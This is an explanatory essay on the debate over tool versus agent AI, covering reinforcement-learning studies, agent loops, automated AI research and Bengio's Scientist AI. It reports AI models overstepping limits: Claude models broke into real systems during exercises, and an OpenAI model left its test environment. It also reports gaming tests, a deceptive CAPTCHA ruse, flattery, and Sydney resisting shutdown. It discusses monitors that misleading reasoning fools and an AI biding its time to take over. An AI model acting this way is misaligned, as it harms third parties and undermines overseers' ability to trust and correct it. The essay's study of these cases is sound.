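Eric Drexler, of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, thought that people could get the benefits of general intelligence without relying on a general agent. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) called his alternative "comprehensive AI services". In his slides for a workshop that January, *The Comprehensive AI Services framework*, he argued that the research and development that produces AI systems is a collection of tasks, which AI systems can themselves automate. As they do, the technology improves itself, and eventually it can supply a service for any task people want done. Drexler held that this ability to develop new services *is* general intelligence. Agents would be one kind of product among others, and not "a natural or necessary engine of progress", as quoted in the EA Forum's entry *Comprehensive AI services*.

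This is a good reply to the idea that only a self-improving agent could lead to rapid progress, but a weaker reply to Gwern. In a passage from *Superintelligence* that Gwern quotes, the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already argued that nobody could write special-purpose software for every task in a modern economy, partly because the tasks would change before the work was finished. Drexler proposes automating the writing of this software. But then something has to decide which services to develop, then test and revise them, thousands of times, and a person who approves each step will slow the process just as the overseer slowed the trading program. The pressure to remove people would be strongest in AI research itself, which Drexler expects to be the source of the improvement.

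Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard, answered Gwern's essay in 2023. He didn't dispute that agents are useful or that people will build them, but he argued that their intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a huge, fixed body of text. This can take trillions of small adjustments, and Barak argued that nobody could make that many if the model had to act and wait for a reward each time. For a system like GPT-3.5, he estimated that training the predictor took 99.9% of the computing. The rest went to a light "adapter" that turned the predictor into a chatbot, and a similar adapter could turn it into an agent.

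Barak therefore accepts much of the economic argument but rejects the one about intelligence. His view also supports Gwern's argument in one respect, because if the adapter takes so few resources, turning a tool into an agent takes few as well.

### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Barak's figure soon looked too high. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model called R1-Zero in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). DeepSeek took a model that had learned by prediction and trained it further by reinforcement learning alone, without showing it any human examples of reasoning. For each problem the model wrote 16 answers, and a program rewarded those that were correct and in the right format. Training then made an answer more or less likely according to its advantage,

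*A* = (*r* − mean) / spread,

where *r* is the answer's reward, and the mean and the spread (the standard deviation) are those of all 16 rewards. If 4 of the 16 are right, and we ignore the format reward, each right answer has an advantage of about 1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6.

Reinforcement learning raised R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a hard American school mathematics competition, from 15.6% to 77.9%. Accuracy reached 86.7% when DeepSeek sampled several answers and took the most common one. The reinforcement learning used 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% as much computing as the original training, according to *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). This large improvement therefore took only about 4% of the total computing, and the rest went into training the predictor.

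That could mean the model learned to do something new, or learned to do reliably what it could already do occasionally. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tried to tell these apart using pass@*k*, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. A model with a 1% chance of success per attempt has a 92% chance of solving the problem within 256 attempts. If reinforcement learning adds abilities, the trained model should solve more problems than the original ("base") model however large *k* gets. If it only makes existing successes more frequent, the base model should catch up as *k* grows.

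They compared models on mathematics, programming and visual reasoning, and the base models caught up. In mathematics, the base models usually needed tens or hundreds of attempts to catch up, and with more attempts they pulled ahead. The table gives results from one training run of a 7-billion-parameter model, tested on 821 competition problems that it hadn't trained on.

| Training steps | Solved in 1 attempt | Solved within 256 attempts |
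|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, a base model solved 23 at least once, and its trained version solved 19, all among those 23. Lucky guesses don't explain the base model's result. When Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind its correct answers to 25 very hard problems from another test, they found at least one sound argument for 24 of them. They also claim that all the reasoning in the trained models already exists in the base models, but this has less support, since one of the main tests behind it used only two problems.

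The result favours Barak, but it matters less in practice than it might seem. Someone who can't check answers can't pick the right one out of 256, so what matters to them is the improvement from 10% to 28%. Reliability can also amount to a new ability when a task has many steps. A model that gets each step right half the time will finish a 20-step task about once in a million attempts, but at 95% per step it will finish 36% of the time. The training was also short, at 450 steps compared with R1-Zero's 10,400.

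Yue and colleagues did find that training a model on worked solutions from a stronger model expanded what it could solve. Learning from fixed data, the way Gwern's tools learn, added something that trial and error had not. But the worked solutions came from DeepSeek-R1, which had itself gone through reinforcement learning.

Later studies help explain when trial and error gets stuck. If all of a model's answers to a problem are wrong, every reward equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) found that ordinary reinforcement learning lowered the share of problems solved within 256 attempts by an average of 0.5 percentage points across five models. When they showed the models a teacher's solutions to a few problems at the edge of the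 models' ability before reinforcement learning, the share rose to 9.8 points above the base models' share.

Reinforcement learning can also combine skills a model already has. *Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) describes an experiment by Yuan and colleagues in which models learned two functions, *f* and *g*, separately. The models then learned through reinforcement learning to compute *f*(*g*(*x*)), though nobody had shown them the combination. *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite* (2025) reports a similar result, and finds that a model that had memorised the combined task beforehand only became more reliable at it. In Qu's own experiments, however, small models that could perform every component still failed to improve if they never happened to produce a complete solution during training.

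Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, blame the narrowing on the usual order of training, in which a model imitates worked solutions before reinforcement learning begins. When they skipped the imitation stage, their 1-billion-parameter model improved both with one attempt and with 32. The order of training can't be the whole explanation, because the mathematics models that Yue and colleagues tested had skipped that stage too. Thirty-two attempts may also have been too few for the base model to catch up.

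Researchers can study this more closely in chess, because they can check every move. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models on human games, then on written-out lines of play, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. On easy puzzles, reinforcement learning mostly raised the probability of correct moves that were already likely. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised the probability of a correct move that had started below 5%, and sometimes that of a wrong move.

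Shen and colleagues also estimated the best way to divide a fixed amount of computing between the stages of training. As the total grew, the best share for reinforcement learning rose from about 20% to 28%, far above the 0.1% that Barak's figure left for everything after prediction. But starting reinforcement learning early, from a weak predictor, helped little. The results support Gwern's case for reinforcement learning. They don't show that a system must act in the outside world to become more intelligent, because all of these models, including R1-Zero, learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers.

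## Which was built, and who still argues for tools?

By April 2023, millions of people had used chatbots, and it seemed reasonable to ask who had been right. West (2023) put the question to EA Forum readers in *Can we evaluate the "tool versus agent" AGI prediction?*, a month after OpenAI released GPT-4. He asked partly because some plans for making AI safe depend on it staying tool-like.

JP Addison thought both sides had been fairly wrong. A single system was useful for far more things than Karnofsky's side would have predicted, yet it was "extremely non-agentic", and Addison would have expected so much general ability to require agency. After rereading the 2012 post, Addison gave Karnofsky some credit for arguing that AI needn't be an agent, but still expected agents to arrive. A commenter called Habryka doubted that the systems were so passive, since they predict what humans write and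 humans are agents. Sydney, a Microsoft chatbot, had even tried to talk users out of shutting it down. Addison replied that GPT-4 could pass a law school admission test, but the testers at ARC Evals had apparently needed to coax it into showing any initiative.

Another commenter, kokotajlod, thought developers were clearly heading for agents, and said it would count against this view if, in five years, the best systems were still basically autocomplete, unable to learn as they went along or to take long series of actions without people, for some reason other than an agreement to hold agents back. The five years end in April 2028, but systems were already taking long series of actions by 2026. Addison and kokotajlod could both be right, because Addison was describing the models of April 2023 and kokotajlod was describing the direction of development.

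RobertM rejected the distinction between tools and agents. He argued that a plan is useful because it steers the future towards a narrow target, so it hardly matters whether the system that produces it can also act. He added that if the developer doesn't connect the system to anything, someone on the internet will, and that people had just shown how quickly this can happen.

### One model, two uses

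A language model takes in text and produces more text. In a simple chatbot, a person reads the output and decides what to do with it, which makes the system a tool in Karnofsky's sense. To get an agent, a programmer puts the same model in a loop:

1. A program gives the model a task and a list of commands it can use, such as opening a file or running some code.
2. The model writes some reasoning, then a command in an agreed format.
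3. The program runs the command.
4. The program adds the result to the text and passes everything back to the model.
5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model writes that it has finished or the program stops it.

Engineers call these commands "tool calls", which has nothing to do with tool AI.

When an engineer's data pipeline breaks, a model used as a chatbot can list likely causes and suggest a repair. The same model run in an agent loop can read the error logs, change the code and run the tests. Anthropic has described its model Claude doing this and then asking an engineer whether to deploy the repair, according to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). Claude works as an agent there until the last step, when it works as a tool because the engineer makes the decision.

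Karnofsky was therefore right that programmers can separate calculating from executing. The separation falls between steps 2 and 3, where a programmer can add a request for approval with a few lines of code. Tallinn was also right, because the loop is much like his trivial master program. Karnofsky had thought that connecting a tool this way would be neither easy nor tempting, but with language models it turned out to be both.

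The separation is also less useful than it was in Karnofsky's sketch. His tool finishes calculating, shows a complete plan with its likely effects, and waits. A model in a loop can't show the complete plan, because each command depends on what the earlier ones turned up. People can approve the commands one at a time, but then the work stops at each command and they see only a small step. They can ask for a full plan in advance, but the model would have to write it without the information from the first few steps.

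### Agents in AI research

AI companies now use agents heavily in their own research, which is where Drexler expected automation to drive progress. In OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published on 18 November, the company estimated how often its agents finish research tasks without anyone stepping in. The Rundown AI gives these figures:

| Time the task would take a person | March 2026 | October 2026 |
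|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The mix of tasks changed between March and October, so some of the improvement may come from researchers choosing better tasks to hand over. OpenAI's researchers also complained about the agents' judgement, and when asked about particular ideas behind one recent model, GPT-6 Astra, they credited people with them. Even so, agents ran for an average of about 46 hours per researcher per day in October. Nobody can check that much work step by step in one day, so researchers must be letting the agents take most steps unreviewed.

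The Rundown AI also reports Anthropic's estimate that the share of the company's AI research and development led by Claude rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August. "Leading" means completing most of a task from a broad instruction under human supervision, and the estimate relies partly on ratings by Claude. In November, the testing organisation METR published a similar overall finding in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which adds that these abilities are getting harder to measure.

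This strongly supports Gwern's economic argument, at least in a field where mistakes usually do little harm and software can check much of the work. People still choose the tasks and judge the results, but they have mostly stopped deciding on each action, the part of the job Karnofsky wanted them to keep.

### A harm that required acting

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which a model has to retrieve secret information from a fictional target. The models were told there was no internet access, but the exercises were connected to the internet by mistake. In each run, the model actively worked for roughly 10 to 34 hours, alternating between reasoning and commands with no human turns.

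Anthropic found that the models reasoned with bias, reading the evidence in whatever way justified carrying on, and acted recklessly, continuing with the task even when this could harm someone. The investigators found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide what the models had done.

RobertM's claim that the power to act hardly matters looks weak here. If the program had displayed each command and waited, the commands would not have harmed anyone's systems until a person ran them, and that person might have noticed that the target was a real company. In 2012 Yudkowsky expected an advanced tool going wrong to look mostly like an advanced agent going wrong, but in these cases a tool would only have suggested the break-ins that the agent carried out.

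But the person would have been reading misleading explanations. In the incident that worried Anthropic most, the model repeatedly wrote that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it wasn't. In July, Anthropic had said that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. In September, it concluded that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models had written. Its tests showed that an automated monitor reading the model's reasoning would also have been misled and would have missed the incident. When investigators questioned the model afterwards, it admitted possible harm more readily if they told it that no outside observer would see its answers.

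Karnofsky's condition was that a fixed routine should write the report, and a trained model that explains its own work doesn't meet it. Someone approving the model's commands would need to check the commands and the target as well as the model's account of them. Software can do some of this checking. Anthropic found that the program that blocks dangerous actions in its coding product would have stopped two of the three incidents it examined closely, and that its newer live monitors reliably catch such behaviour.

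### What Karnofsky and Yudkowsky have written since

Karnofsky changed his mind about AI risk long before these systems existed. In *Three Key Issues I've Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) recalled that he had once assumed experts had good reasons for not worrying about it, and had thought the difference between tools and agents was a strong candidate. After moving to San Francisco in 2013, he met more people who worked in machine learning and got the impression that their colleagues mostly hadn't considered the question. Then Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* drew much praise and, in his view, no convincing criticism. He noticed that no AI researcher was using an argument like his own about tools, which made him doubt that the distinction was important at all.

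That is evidence about experts and only indirectly about machines. Karnofsky gave a more direct reason in *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, a longer account he wrote while at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy. He thought reinforcement learning might make it much easier and faster to build an effective agent than an effective tool. Combined with deep learning, it also seemed to make it extremely hard to see how a program reaches its results. In 2012 he had known that both were possible but had thought them unlikely. The second is close to Yudkowsky's point about the Netflix program. Karnofsky added that he wasn't ruling out the tool approach but now saw a greater risk that it would prove infeasible.

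Karnofsky joined Anthropic in 2025 and is married to its president. He told Wiblin on the *80,000 Hours* podcast that July that he was not exactly a neutral party. He also said that the best strategy for an AI that wanted to take over might be to stay helpful and harmless and wait, because people would put it in charge of more and more. This is a worry about systems with aims of their own, which he had argued in 2012 a tool would not have.

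Yudkowsky still thinks that calling AI a tool is a mistake, but his reasons have changed. He and Nate Soares, his colleague at MIRI, give three in *Aren't AIs just tools?*, part of the online material for their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The first is that developers train AI systems rather than design them piece by piece, so they can't get a docile tool just by wanting one. Their example is Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which sometimes cheated on programming tasks, without being asked to, by writing code that returned the answers the tests expected. They attribute this to training, which rewards any cheating that goes undetected.

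This argument is stronger than the one from 2012, which was about gaps in a design that a programmer might someday fill. But the example has little to do with acting, because a tool that only displays code can also display code that cheats, and the reader then has to catch it.

Their second reason is that language models already take initiative. They mention an OpenAI model that left its test environment to repair a broken test, and GPT-4, which got a human worker to solve a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to keep programs out) by claiming to have a vision impairment. The GPT-4 case is weaker evidence if Addison was right that testers had to push the model to do such things. Their third reason, which is consistent with Gwern's view, is that companies want agents because users and investors do. Only the first reason would be an objection to deliberately building a tool.

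### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, one of the pioneers of deep learning, has set out to build an AI that tries to understand the world without having goals in it. Bengio (2025), in *AI Catastrophic Risks & Scientist AI Solution*, proposed this "Scientist AI" and suggested using it to watch over agents. His nonprofit, LawZero, treats agency as a combination of the means to act, goals, and intelligence, and wants to limit the first two while increasing the third. Karnofsky's tool, by comparison, mainly limits the means to act.

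Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, describe a system with three stages:

1. **Sorting the data.** Before training, a program rewrites most text as a record of who claimed what. "This drug is safe" becomes "the manufacturer wrote that this drug is safe". Only things like measurements, proofs and the results of computations go in as plain facts.
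2. **Predicting.** The system learns to estimate *P*(*y* | *x*), the probability that statement *y* is true given *x* and all the data. A second component, the Explainer, can propose intermediate statements that bear on the question, and the predictor gives each of those a probability too.
3. **Releasing the answer.** Ordinary code decides whether to release the estimate. It first has the predictor estimate whether releasing it would cause certain harms. If the answer would raise the odds of harm too far above what they would be with no answer, the code withholds it.

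The first stage lets the system learn from human writing without imitating it. A chatbot trained on many pleas not to be shut down may produce one itself, as Sydney did. The Scientist AI would instead try to explain why a person wrote such a plea.

The most important rule is that nothing that happens in the world as a result of the system's answers may affect which version of the system training produces. Bengio and colleagues call this "consequence invariance". It excludes the kind of signal that made GPT-4o flatter people, since a user's thumbs-up is a consequence of an answer. The rule resembles Karnofsky's requirement that fixed routines produce the report, but it applies to a system that learns its routines instead of having people write them.

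The predictor corresponds only to `prediction_function` in Karnofsky's pseudocode. It doesn't go through a list of actions or pick the highest-scoring one. If someone wants a plan, other code has to propose the options, and the predictor estimates what each would do. A search for storage space could still propose overwriting the music, but that search would run in code that people can inspect.

The main result of the 2026 paper is a bound on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, meaning one likely to cause a particular serious harm even with the check in the third stage:

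chance of a dangerous predictor ≤ *C* × *R*

All possible predictors can be grouped by how well they score in training. If predictors were drawn at random, before any training, some share of each group would be dangerous, and *R* is the largest of these shares. *C* is the largest factor by which training could multiply that share. If *R* were one in a billion and *C* were a thousand, the chance of a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

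Bengio and colleagues expect *R* to be tiny because a serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. If a plot needs 20 separate underestimates of danger, and each has a 1 in 10 chance of happening by accident, the chance of all 20 happening together is 1 in 10<sup>20</sup>, assuming the mistakes are independent. But a predictor that misunderstood one family of toxins could get all 20 questions wrong at once, so the argument also needs such shared errors to be rare. *C* should be small because training never rewards harmful outcomes, though this is also an argument rather than a measurement.

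The bound also doesn't cover mistakes caused by missing data, deliberate misuse, or agents that people build on top of the predictor. Bengio and colleagues specify what the sorting stage must achieve but don't give a finished algorithm for it. In *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026), LawZero describes the result as a formal case that relies on assumptions, and proposes experiments to test them. In one of its recent experiments, ordinary language models with 8 to 32 billion parameters could detect when researchers had disturbed their internal activity. That result is relevant to whether a model can detect that it is in training, but the experiment didn't test the Scientist AI.

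### Does it solve the reporting problem?

The Scientist AI handles one part of the 2012 problem fairly well. In Viliam_Bur's example, a program tells a patient that death is certain, and the patient's despair makes the prediction come true. The Scientist AI's predictor can estimate separately what would happen after each possible announcement, and it gets no reward in training for announcements that come true. If "you will recover" and "you will die" would both be accurate once announced, the surrounding code chooses between them by a written rule. People can check that rule, though somebody still has to write a good one.

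It also helps with deciding which effects to mention. In Yudkowsky's music example, the program lacked information about what people value. A predictor trained on a large amount of human writing has that information, and it can answer questions about any statement in plain language. An operator could ask for the probability that the computer's owners would object to something the plan does, without first thinking of music. The answer may not be reliable for a very unusual plan, and the built-in check only looks for harms that people have specified.

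Explaining the reasoning is the hardest part. The Explainer states the intermediate steps in ordinary sentences, and the training penalises steps whose probabilities don't fit together, so a plausible explanation that doesn't support its conclusion should score badly. This is better than asking a chatbot why it did something. But Bengio and colleagues accept that they have only partly solved the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, or getting a system to reveal what it has worked out internally. The predictor might contain information that it can't put into sentences. A few sentences about Deep Blue's pawn move, for instance, would leave out most of the calculation behind it.

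Wiblin summarised two broader complaints from critics when he interviewed Bengio in April 2026. The method may be less technically solid in practice than on paper. It may also arrive too late, because the leading companies' systems are improving so quickly and cost so much to match. Bengio told Fortune (2026) that the pressure to automate work and cut costs is "irresistible", and he doesn't think a technical solution is enough without good governance.

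According to Wiblin, Bengio now believes that he can turn the predictor into a capable agent without losing its safety guarantees, and LawZero is working on this. So even the leading advocate of non-agentic AI plans to build an agent with it, much as Gwern would have predicted. In the meantime, LawZero proposes using the predictor to review what other companies' agents are about to do and block anything harmful, a job Karnofsky gave to a person.
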